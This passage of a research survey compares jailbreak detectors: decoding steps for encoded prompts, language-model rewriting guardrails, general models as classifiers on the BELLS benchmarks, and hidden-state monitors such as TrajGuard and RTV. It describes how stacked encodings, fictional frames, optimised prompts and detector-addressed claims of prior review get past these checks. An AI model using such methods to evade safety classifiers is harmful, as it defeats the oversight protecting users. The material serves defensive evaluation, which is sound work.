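| Llama Guard 3 | Decoded text and text before decoding | 49% | 35.5% |

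Replacing the original text with a decoded version made Llama Guard 3 less effective. Most of the drop came from one attack, which writes the request as a code-completion task. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these prompts as written but only 21% after the language model turned them into prose. The code format itself had triggered some of the lost detections, since it also raised the share of harmless requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged from 10% to 61%.

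Checking the prompt both before and after decoding lowered attack success for all five classifiers on both protected models in the study, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests in all ten cases. Adding the text from before decoding raised refusals by 21 points with WildGuard and about 2 points with Llama Guard 3. The refusal figures include refusals by the protected model itself, which refused 25.8% of harmless requests with no classifier, on a benchmark meant to provoke needless refusals. None of the 30 setups kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

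### Wrong decodings

Ordinary text can pass for encoded text, especially when it is short. "Cold" shifted three letters along the alphabet is "frog", and a program that looks for English cannot tell which one the user meant. In *DecipherGuard*'s pseudocode, the method accepts the first shift that the language detector labels English, but in the paper's description it picks the most English-like of all 26 candidates. The second approach is safer, but neither is reliable for a single word.

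The Base64 test in Reflex-Guard is looser still. Its published formula matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes every letter and digit, so almost every English prompt contains a match. The word "open" in the library question matches, for example, and decodes to three bytes that are not valid text. A stricter decoder would require a longer run of characters and discard unreadable results.

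When the detector keeps the original prompt, a wrong decoding cannot hide an attack, but each version it checks adds another chance of a false alarm, as each window does in a perplexity filter. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% per version and errors were independent, the rate per prompt would be about 14% for 156 versions and 0.3% for three. Versions of the same prompt are related, so their errors will often coincide. The classifier may also raise more false alarms on badly decoded text than on ordinary prose.

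Technical prompts are the most likely to trigger false alarms. Louck and colleagues' scanner blocked none of 1,000 ordinary harmless shopping carts, but it blocked six of 50 texts in a stress test that included developer documentation and policies in several languages. The scanner had no Base64 decoder yet, so these results don't measure how decoding would affect false alarms.

A fair test of a decoding step needs harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each risky example with a harmless one of similar form. Its harmless examples include a request to decode "Hello World" from Base64 and a question about an order numbered A7B3D, which resembles text with random characters inserted. Tests of repeated decoding would also need harmless prompts with two or three layers of encoding, such as a programmer's question about Base64 data in a web address.

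### Rewriting with a language model

Fixed decoders undo only the obfuscation methods their developers anticipated. A language model can interpret others, and in principle it can undo several layers in one step. The Structure Rewriting Guardrail, which Broomfield and colleagues developed in 2025, uses a language model to restate the prompt as a plain English instruction without answering it. The protected model then receives the restatement. If it refuses, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the protected model receives the original prompt, which it may still refuse.

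This design follows a form of *AgentTrust*'s rule, because the protected model can refuse either version of the prompt, so rewriting can only add refusals. With GPT-4o doing both jobs, attack success fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, which also uses a language model to check prompts, allowed 7% of attacks but refused 42% of harmless prompts.

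Unlike the *DecipherGuard* test, this one included harmless prompts in the same disguises as the attacks. It covered two image-based disguises. Both split the request into pictures of words, and one also replaced words according to a colour code, so it stacks two changes. The published rates average the two disguises, so they do not show how well the guardrail handled the stacked one. The test included no text encodings such as Base64.

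Broomfield and colleagues recommend using a rewriting model at least as capable as the protected one. A weaker model may fail to decode a prompt that the protected model can follow, and its restatement would omit the harmful request. The extra safety takes a lot of computation, since a harmless prompt requires a rewrite, answers to both the rewritten and original versions, and a check for refusal.

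A rewriting model can also lose information that a fixed decoder would keep. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with WildGuard on their six image attacks, comparing an exact transcription of the text in the image with two kinds of rewriting:

| What WildGuard read | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transcription | 92% | 69% | 79.6% |
| Rewritten without decoding | 42% | 46% | 25.0% |
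| Rewritten and decoded | 69% | 48% | 39.6% |

The last column shows how many of the meaningful words in the original harmful request survived. Rewriting removed many of them, so WildGuard blocked fewer attacks. It also blocked fewer harmless prompts. Compared with rewriting alone, decoding raised detection by 27 points and false alarms by only 2, which is the best evidence in the study that the decoding itself helped. WildGuard still caught the most attacks when given the exact transcription, partly because it flagged so many prompts, harmful or not.

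These results support using fixed decoders first where they apply, because they restore the exact text with very little computation. A language model could then rewrite only the prompts that still look encoded, and its output would be classified alongside the other versions. Neither Broomfield and colleagues nor Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this combination or applied rewriting repeatedly.

### Decoding the training data

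Developers who add a decoding step also have to decide whether to decode the classifier's training examples. The clearest evidence comes from a different detection task, telling AI-generated text from human writing. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, studied normalization, a simple kind of decoding that replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones and removes invisible characters. They trained one detector on raw text and another on normalized text, then ran each on both kinds. The detection rate here is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector flagged, with the false alarm rate set to 1%:

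| Training text | Text in use | Detection rate | Points lost to disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 3.39 |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 0.41 |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 0.92 |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 15.80 |

A detector trained on normalized text also needs normalized text in use. When live text was left raw, the detector caught only 11% of texts with lookalike letters and 1% of those with invisible spaces. Training on raw text and normalizing live text gave the best result, but its lead over the two setups that treated training and live text the same way is small. Three training runs of a single setup differed by up to 10.7 points, so only the poor result in the last row is clearly different from the others.

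Training on normalized text hurt the detector because normalization had turned many disguised examples into exact copies of plain ones. Removing the duplicates eliminated about a third of the examples from the main source of attacks, so the detector never learned what those disguises looked like. When trained on raw text instead, it caught 86% of texts with lookalike letters and 74% of those with invisible spaces, even without normalized input.

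A jailbreak classifier trained only on decoded prompts could fail whenever its decoder misses a layer of encoding, which is more likely when encodings are nested. Keeping disguised prompts in the training data, while still decoding live ones, would give the classifier some exposure to the kind of text its decoder misses. The disguised prompts would have to include harmless ones as well as attacks.

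## General-purpose language models as detectors

A general-purpose language model can decode a prompt and judge it in one step, without training for the task. The operator gives it the user's prompt and asks for a label. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used the instruction "Please classify the following prompt as harmful or not" and told the model to answer only with 1 or 0.

The wording of the instruction affects accuracy, but not in the same way for every model. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on 1,400 undisguised requests. GPT-5.2 labelled 93.9% correctly with a short question, 86.1% with a longer one written like a content policy, and 89.8% when the longer version also listed categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate with the longer versions, labelling 84.5% correctly with either one, compared with 74.5% with the short question.

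### Reading through several layers

A large model's general training text contains Base64, simple ciphers, many languages and a lot of fiction. The library question, translated into German and then put through ROT13, becomes "Jnaa znpug qvr Ovoyvbgurx nz Fnzfgnt nhs?" A capable model can recognise the cipher, recover the German and work out that the user is asking when the library opens on Saturday, without being told which decoder to run first or when to stop. A small classifier often misses combinations that are absent from its training examples.

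However, a model that must answer with a single digit has little room to decode the prompt first. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it may not manage to undo a long or nested encoding before answering. If it can reason first, it can write out the decoded text and then judge it. Waibl and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest level each model allowed, to limit cost and delay, so their results may understate what the same models could detect.

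### The 2025 BELLS study

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared general models with specialized detectors on the BELLS benchmark in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of eleven categories, and turned them into 4,165 attacks of three kinds. The 548 syntactic attacks change the characters, for example by encoding or reversing the text. The 3,557 narrative attacks put the request into a ready-made template, such as a role-play or a story within a story. The 60 generated attacks come from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request to get past another.

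The BELLS score combines the detection rate on disguised requests, $D_{\text{disguised}}$, the detection rate on direct ones, $D_{\text{direct}}$, and the false alarm rate, $F$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}D_{\text{disguised}} + \frac{1}{4}D_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - F).$$

A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. To keep the narrative attacks from overwhelming the others, Mariaccia and colleagues weighted the three classes in $D_{\text{disguised}}$ at about 0.70 for narrative, 0.19 for syntactic and 0.11 for generated attacks. Even so, a detector that missed every syntactic attack would lose only about 0.05 of its score.

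| Detector | Disguised requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | False alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

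All six general models in the study scored higher than all five specialized systems. LLM Guard caught most disguised attacks but at most 3.3% of direct requests in any category of harm, which suggests that it responded to the disguise. Its false alarm rate of zero is misleading because the rate covers only undisguised harmless prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard separated harmful from harmless content poorly once prompts were disguised.

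The general models did well on narrative attacks and worse on generated ones. A generated attack might present a harmful plan as material for a novel, in readable text whose purpose is unclear. The specialized systems had more trouble with syntactic attacks. The *BELLS Leaderboard* from CeSIA, the French research centre behind the benchmark, reports that detection by some of them fell to 0% on Base64 and similar encodings. The result for generated attacks is less certain because it is based on 60 prompts.

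The study provides little direct evidence on stacking. Some of its narrative templates combine several frames, but Mariaccia and colleagues do not report results by number of layers.

NeMo is also a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate instruction, so the line between general and specialized systems is not sharp. It caught direct requests about as often as GPT-4 but raised over twelve times as many false alarms. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage because it also produced the first draft of the benchmark's labels.

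The study also found that models often answer requests that they label as harmful when asked separately to classify them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check can therefore help even if the same model both checks and answers the request, perhaps because a model asked only for a label has no competing instruction to be helpful.

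### BELLS-O and the price of detection

BELLS-O, the 2026 successor, covers 33 detectors and adds cost and delay. For jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues tested 14 general models and five dedicated detectors on 19,049 prompts from four datasets. They labelled a harmless request in a jailbreak template as harmless, so the false alarm rates below come from disguised text:

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
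|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.6% | 14.1% | 0.66 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 | $1.25 |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | free tier |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $0.07 |

Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, but it also flagged four in five harmless prompts. The median false alarm rate was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for dedicated detectors. Part of this difference comes from disagreement about what a detector should flag. Someone who wants to block every jailbreak template, regardless of the request inside it, would count many of those false alarms as correct.

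The dedicated detectors did better on jailbreaks that people had posted online. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of these, compared with 84.2% for GPT-5.2 and 73.6% for GPT-5.4. Many of these jailbreaks are templates that work with any request, so a model asked whether the prompt is harmful may find nothing harmful in it. This dataset had no harmless prompts, so it can't show how often each detector raises false alarms.

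Specialized systems also did well on other tasks. On undisguised requests, the guard classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 0.19 seconds and caught 94.9% of harmful ones with no false alarms, while gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds and caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant. PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with 0.3% false alarms. No general model caught more than 69.2%, but their instruction asked about harm, not injection.

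General models beat the five detectors of attack techniques that Waibl and colleagues tested on the jailbreak datasets. They did not run guard classifiers such as Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 4 on those datasets, and the best of these content classifiers might have come closer to the general models.

### One, two, and three or more transformations

BELLS-O includes one of the few tests of the same detectors on single and stacked attacks. It uses BET, a tool with a library of 148 transformations, such as encodings, fictional worlds or a request for step-by-step answers. Waibl and colleagues applied them singly, in pairs, and in random combinations of three or more to ten harmful requests and one harmless one. Each cell gives the rate for one transformation, then two, then three or more:

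| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% → 94.2% → 97.0% | 0.7% → 3.6% → 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% → 90.8% → 94.6% | 0.0% → 0.8% → 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% → 69.0% → 69.6% | 2.1% → 2.8% → 21.2% |
| PIGuard | 68.2% → 82.7% → 95.2% | 70.3% → 86.0% → 95.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 39.7% → 52.3% → 63.8% | 44.1% → 46.4% → 61.9% |
| **Median, 14 general models** | 85.3% → 88.6% → 88.5% | 2.8% → 5.6% → 23.2% |
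| **Median, 5 dedicated detectors** | 58.9% → 64.1% → 78.8% | 51.7% → 58.4% → 76.6% |

Most detectors flagged more prompts, both harmful and harmless, when transformations were stacked. PIGuard flagged far more of the heavily stacked attacks than of those with a single transformation, but at every level it flagged the harmless request at least as often as the harmful ones. For the general-purpose models, the gap between the median flag rates for harmful and harmless prompts stayed near 83 percentage points with one or two transformations and fell to 65 with three or more. GPT-5.4 kept a gap of about 90 points throughout.

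The 8,233 attack prompts are all variants of ten original requests, so they carry only about as much statistical information as 155 independent prompts. The false alarm rates all come from disguised versions of a single sentence. The table also averages over many combinations, so a particular pair of methods could still lower detection sharply. BELLS-O tests detectors without a protected model, so it does not show which stacked prompts would have gotten a harmful answer from one.

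WildJailbreak covers more varied requests, and its prompts combine several randomly chosen tactics. GPT-5.2 caught 98.7% of the 2,000 harmful prompts and flagged 32.4% of the 210 harmless ones, a gap of 66 points. Grok 4.1 Fast caught 85.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 13.8% of the harmless ones, a gap of 72 points. False alarms, more than missed attacks, seem to be the main weakness of these models on stacked frames.

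### What greater capability changes

Within a model family, newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, and the false alarm rate fell in five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and detected a similar share of attacks. In three of the five pairs, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, detection also fell.

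When both rates fall, the newer model may be better at telling jailbreaks from harmless prompts, or it may simply require more evidence before it answers 1. Researchers cannot tell which from a one-digit label, because it has no threshold they could adjust to equalise the models' false alarm rates.

The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which caught 88.2% of attacks, compared with 67.3% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Some of that difference came from the scoring. The smaller model often wrote a refusal instead of a label, and Waibl and colleagues excluded those replies. On prompts that both models labelled, the difference was 18.5 points, and counting the refusals as flags narrows it to 11.1.

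### Combined techniques in a red-teaming challenge

People readily combine techniques, even in a short session. In a challenge run by Giarrusso and colleagues, students had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families. Role-play and other fictional scenarios appeared in 696 of the 1,364 conversations, techniques that set the model's goals against each other in 624, and encoding and other obfuscation in 139. Based on the seven counts, conversations that used any technique combined about 1.8 families on average. The average number of separate techniques must be higher, since each family contains several. Ordinary users may therefore stack mainly fictional scenarios and conflicting goals rather than obfuscation.

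Giarrusso and colleagues then tested GPT-5 as a detector on 91 conversations in which the attack had succeeded. GPT-5 saw only the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It recognised 65.9% of the attacks, and 78.0% when its instructions included the researchers' taxonomy of techniques. The taxonomy helped in 13 conversations and hurt in 2, a split unlikely to occur by chance (p ≈ 0.007).

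The test had no harmless conversations, so it cannot show whether the taxonomy improved GPT-5's judgement or made it more likely to flag any conversation. Some tasks involved getting the model to state falsehoods, and the user's messages in these may look innocent. Recognition improved most on those tasks, by 29.4 percentage points.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques than at noticing an attack. In a second test, it saw the whole conversation except the model's last reply and had to list the techniques that were working. On average, it found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For specific techniques within those families, it found 14% and 20%. An operator could not rely on these lists to decide which layers to strip from a stacked prompt.

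### The capability-gap argument

Wei and colleagues warned about weak filters, which an attacker can evade with a disguise that the protected model can undo but the filter cannot. The wider the gap in ability between the model and the filter, the more such disguises exist. Research in 2025 on resource asymmetry raised the same concern about lightweight detectors that guard much larger models.

Stacking can widen the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protected model can undo any one layer with probability 0.95 and the detector with probability 0.80, independently for each layer. The share of prompts with $k$ layers that the protected model can read exceeds the detector's share by

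$$0.95^k - 0.80^k.$$

This difference is 15 percentage points for one layer, 26 for two and 35 for three. It peaks at about nine layers, then shrinks because the protected model can no longer read most of the prompts either.

Encodings provide the clearest test, since nobody can judge an encoded request without reading it. Waibl and colleagues applied one encoding each, such as Base64, ROT13 or leetspeak, to 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones:

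| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 93.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.6% | 2.3% | 91.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.8% | 0.0% | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.0% | 1.0% | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 81.0% | 16.9 |
| Ministral 3B | 77.7% | 66.0% | 11.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 evidently decoded most of these prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 showed no sign of decoding any. Ministral 3B, a small general model, caught most of the attacks but flagged the harmless prompts nearly as often, so it was mainly reacting to the encoding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern because Waibl and colleagues counted blocks by Anthropic's safety filter as flags. Leaving out those blocks lowers the model's false alarm rate across all the jailbreak datasets from 14.4% to 3.5%.

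GPT-5-nano did far better than GPT-5-mini despite being smaller, so size alone does not explain the results. GPT-5-nano took about twice as long per prompt, averaged over all the datasets, so it may have reasoned more before answering.

If so, a model acting as a detector can miss a request that another copy of the same model, the one being protected, is able to decode. The detector must answer at once, while the protected copy may have thousands of tokens to work with. ASCII art, which draws letters out of keyboard characters, may be an example. GPT-5.2 flagged only 11.6% of harmful requests in that form, and the median for general models was 10.1%. Those misses matter only if the protected model can read the drawings, which Waibl and colleagues did not test.

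The argument applies much less to frames, such as a role-play or an invented emergency. These are in plain text, and the difficulty is deciding whether the request is harmful in context. This may be why more capable models did not reliably have higher detection rates in BELLS-O, where encodings were a small part of the test. A detector also does not need to understand every prompt. It can flag text it cannot interpret, as a statistical filter does, but this blocks harmless encoded prompts too.

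### The cost of a stronger detector

Using the protected model itself as the detector removes most of the gap at a fairly small added cost. GPT-5.2 costs $14 per million output tokens, so a 500-token reply costs 0.7 cents. The BELLS-O check costs about 0.1 cents per prompt, because the detector reads the prompt but writes only a single digit. Checking every prompt would add roughly an eighth to the bill, or more if the detector reasoned before each label.

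The total cost is still large for a busy service. At BELLS-O prices, checking a million prompts costs about $1,050 with GPT-5.2 and $66 with PIGuard. Cheaper general models come closer to PIGuard's price, with Grok 4.1 Fast at $97 and GPT-5-mini at $105. An operator can also reserve the expensive detector for prompts that a cheap first check flags.

Delay may be the harder constraint. In the jailbreak tests, the median general model took 37 times as long as the median dedicated detector, although the timings for locally run detectors exclude network time. A user would notice an extra second before each reply, and an AI agent making hundreds of calls would lose several minutes.

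### When the prompt disrupts the detector

A general-purpose model reads the suspect text with the same abilities it uses to follow instructions, so the text can distract it from classifying. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b returned no usable label for 24.9% of the jailbreak and injection prompts. In most of these cases it refused, as if it had been asked to carry out the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned no label for 10.3%, mainly because its reply reached the length limit before it gave one.

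An operator can flag any prompt for which the model returns no label. This would work well for gpt-oss-20b, since only 86 of its 4,827 written refusals were responses to harmless prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it would produce many false positives, because more than half of the model's 1,891 overlong replies were responses to harmless prompts.

A confident wrong label is more dangerous because nothing reveals the failure. An adaptive attacker could add text addressed to the detector, such as a claim that someone has already reviewed the prompt and found it safe. Waibl and colleagues used fixed attacks and left out methods that optimise a prompt against a particular model, so their detection rates do not show how well detectors withstand adaptive attacks. Trained classifiers are also vulnerable to such attacks, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking showed against Anthropic's exchange classifier.

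## Detectors that read the protected model's internal state

Detectors that read the protected model's hidden states avoid the capability gap between a weak detector and a stronger model, because they use the model's own representation of the prompt.

### Measuring a hidden state

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a list of several thousand numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. To build a detector, researchers run known harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the hidden states at chosen layers. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these recordings, as Anthropic did for Constitutional Classifiers++. They can also measure how far a new prompt's hidden states are from those of the harmful and harmless prompts.

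Ordinary distance works poorly here because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by the group's normal spread. For a group with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance of a hidden state $h$ is

$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu).$$

A small shift in a direction where harmless prompts barely differ from each other can count more than a large shift in a direction where they differ a lot.

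A simpler measure is the cosine similarity between a new hidden state and a single "refusal direction", which is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research linked this direction to whether a model refuses. The similarity is 1 if the hidden state and the refusal direction point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite.

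### Why disguises might not help

A model cannot answer a disguised request without working out what the request means. If someone translates the library question into German and applies ROT13, a model that replies with the opening hours must have represented the library and the day somewhere in its layers. This remains true when more transformations are added. If the model never recovers the meaning, it cannot answer the request, so a detector's failure to flag it does no harm.

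This argument has two gaps. First, the meaning has to be present where and when the detector checks for it. A model may decode a request only while writing its reply, after a detector that checks the prompt has finished. Second, the model may represent what a request asks for without representing it as harmful, as mismatched generalization predicts for encodings that safety training did not cover. A detector that compares hidden states with those from plain harmful prompts might then find little similarity.

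*TrajGuard* provides evidence of the first gap. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of harmless prompts, but they moved towards the harmful group as the model wrote its reply. They crossed the detector's threshold almost immediately in Vicuna-7B, but took more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

### Following the reply as the model writes it

TrajGuard therefore monitors the reply. Its reference groups come from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each new token $t$ and each of eight layers $l$, it computes

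$$r_{l,t} = d^2_{\text{harmless}}(h_{l,t}) - d^2_{\text{harmful}}(h_{l,t}),$$

which rises as the hidden state moves away from the harmless group and towards the harmful one. The detector averages this value over the last eight tokens, leaving out extremes, and then over the layers. It blends the result $\bar r_t$ with the previous score:

$$p_t = \alpha\,\bar r_t + (1-\alpha)\,p_{t-1}.$$

If the score reaches the threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the reply. A language model, by default the protected model itself, then classifies the prompt and the unfinished reply as safe or unsafe. The system ends the reply if the verdict is "unsafe"; otherwise, it resets the score and lets the reply continue.

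The researchers tested 12 attacks on 100 harmful requests and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the attacks, averaged over the four models:

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (string of odd tokens) | 97% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 64% | 23% | 4% | 1% |
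| Translation | 32% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting, then a frame) | 76% | 29% | 11% | 6% |
| ActorAttack (spread over a conversation) | 79% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 78% | 60% | 34% | 14% |
| Cipher | 29% | 29% | 19% | 14% |
| **All 12 attacks** | 65% | 23% | 8% | 5% |

The paper reports a 95% "defense rate" for TrajGuard, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard stopped about 92% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence.

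The detector stopped only about half of the successful cipher attacks, but this is weaker evidence against reading hidden states than it seems, because many of the misses came from the judge. When the researchers replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on other cipher and DeepInception prompts, the attack success rate fell to about 7% for ciphers and below 3% for DeepInception. The hidden-state monitor had not changed, so it must already have flagged the additional attacks that the new judge stopped, while the original judge, which read the text, had classified them as safe.

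ReNeLLM is the closest to a stacked attack in the table. It rewrites the request and then puts it inside another task, such as continuing a passage of text. TrajGuard cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 76% to 6%, but the study did not test the rewriting and the surrounding task separately, so it does not show whether combining them made detection harder.

The comparison with the two guard classifiers favours TrajGuard, because the classifiers saw only the prompt, while TrajGuard's judge also saw part of the reply. In a fairer test, the researchers removed the hidden-state monitor and called the judge every 40 tokens. False alarms stayed the same, but the added delay rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds per reply. Using hidden states therefore made the system faster, but the test did not measure attack success, so it does not show whether they also helped the system catch more attacks.

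TrajGuard raised no false alarms on 200 ordinary instructions. On 250 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, it increased the false alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Llama Guard 3. Vicuna-7B with no defence already had a rate of 37% on these questions, presumably because it refused many of them itself. Without the judge, the monitor would have added 18.4 points across the two sets, so the hidden-state signal is too imprecise to use alone. None of the harmless prompts were obfuscated, so these results don't show how often the system would interrupt a harmless reply to an encoded question.

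The detector added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3. It typically needed 18 to 33 tokens to detect an attack, but about 86 for DeepInception. A service that streams replies could show several sentences of a harmful answer before the detector catches it, unless the service holds back the most recent text.

### JBShield and its replacement

Checking hidden states before the model replies avoids this problem, if the prompt already gives enough information. JBShield computes two scores from the hidden states of the prompt's last token. One measures resemblance to harmful prompts, and the other measures resemblance to a known type of jailbreak. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high.

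*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) showed that an adaptive attacker could undo much of JBShield's reported protection. It proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). The trajectory is the prompt's path through the model's layers, and RTV does not track the reply.

RTV computes the cosine similarity between the protected model's internal state and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. At layer 18, the similarity usually has opposite signs for harmless and plain harmful prompts. The adaptive attacks that had defeated JBShield were near zero at layer 18 but moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. Reading several layers reveals this inconsistency.

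The detector then measures the Mahalanobis distance from these 15 numbers to each group and keeps the smaller one:

$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\ d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big).$$

The detector flags the prompt if $M(x)$ exceeds a threshold set so that only 5% of the plain calibration prompts exceed it. Derya and Sunar calibrated it with 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and it worked about as well with 20 of each. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 examples of each type of jailbreak.

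Because RTV uses the smaller distance, it treats a plain harmful request as normal. It leaves such requests to the model's refusal training and flags prompts that resemble neither group. In other words, it detects disguises and not harm. The table compares it with JBShield on Llama 3 8B, the only model tested:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
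| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 97% | 100% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (optimised readable text) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

RTV performed worst on PAIR, which produces natural-sounding prompts whose hidden states lie close to those of harmless ones. With 50 prompts per attack, its 58% result on PAIR has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 71%. JBShield also performed worst on PAIR. Its results on other attacks look strong partly because the researchers calibrated it on examples of each attack type. It did much worse in the *HE-Guardrail* study.

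The perfect scores on Base64 and Zulu are harder to interpret because Derya and Sunar measured false alarms only on plain prompts. RTV might also flag harmless questions written in Zulu.

The study did not test stacked attacks. A stack with an outer encoding would probably look unusual enough to flag, while a stack of several fluent frames might evade detection in the same way as PAIR.

RTV withstood adaptive attacks better than JBShield did. An attacker who knew the whole design, including the threshold, succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as against JBShield. The attacker has to move the model's hidden states away from the refusal pattern of harmless prompts to jailbreak it, but keep them close to that pattern to evade RTV. Derya and Sunar tested only attacks that search for a string of tokens, and other methods might avoid this conflict.

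### Separating the goal from the framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameShield, which mainly targets natural-sounding framings. The paper divides each prompt into a goal, which is what the user wants, and a framing, which is how the user presents it. "When does the library open on Saturday?" and a story in which a visitor asks a librarian that question have the same goal but different framings.

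Farzam and colleagues set out to teach a small network to distinguish a prompt's goal from its framing. They had GPT-4.1 write versions of prompts that kept the goal and changed the framing, or kept the framing and changed the goal. Together with the original prompts and plain versions of each goal, this gave 6,269 prompts. They combined these into about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

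The network converts a hidden state into two shorter vectors, $v_g$ for the goal and $v_f$ for the framing. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{overlap}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reconstruct}}.$$

The first term pulls goal vectors together when their prompts share a goal and pushes them apart when they don't, and it does the same for framing vectors when prompts share a framing. The second penalises similarity between $v_g$ and $v_f$. The third requires the two vectors together to hold enough information to rebuild the original hidden state. The protected model's weights stay fixed.

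FrameShield uses only the framing vector, $v_f$. It measures how $v_f$ varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts, then removes the directions that account for 80% of this variation. A new prompt's score is the squared length of what remains of its $v_f$. Ordinary changes of style should score low, and unusual framings higher. FrameShield flags prompts that score above the 95th percentile.

The separation between framing and goal is only partial. On Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap because not every goal makes sense in every framing.

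On the FrameShield paper's own prompts, the version of FrameShield that reads the most informative layer was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield. A simpler version that reads only the last layer beat JBShield on seven models but scored 58% on Llama 2 7B, where JBShield scored 73%. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it does not show which kind of error a detector made. GPT-4.1 generated both the training and test prompts, and its frames may be easier to recognise than those of human attackers.

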